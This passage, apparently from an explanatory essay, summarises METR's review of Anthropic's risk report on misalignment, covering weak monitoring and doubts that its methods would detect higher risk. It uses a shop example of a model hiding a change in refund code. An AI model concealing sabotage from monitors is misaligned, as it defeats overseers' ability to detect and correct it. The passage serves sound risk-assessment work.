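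METR reviewed this argument in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was also that the risk was low, mainly because the models had limited capabilities and less because of the safeguards or the alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

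Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they didn't measure the monitors' detection rates themselves. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers say they changed none of their conclusions during the publication process.

Their doubt about the methods matters more for future models than for the ones they reviewed. If a model can't do much damage, a company may go a long time without a serious incident even with poor monitoring. A more capable replacement could then cause one under the same monitoring. The shop has the same problem if its current model is not capable enough to hide a change in the refund code. Before the shop gives a stronger model the same access to payments, it should measure the detection rate again on that model's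 work, including changes that somebody has tried hard to conceal.
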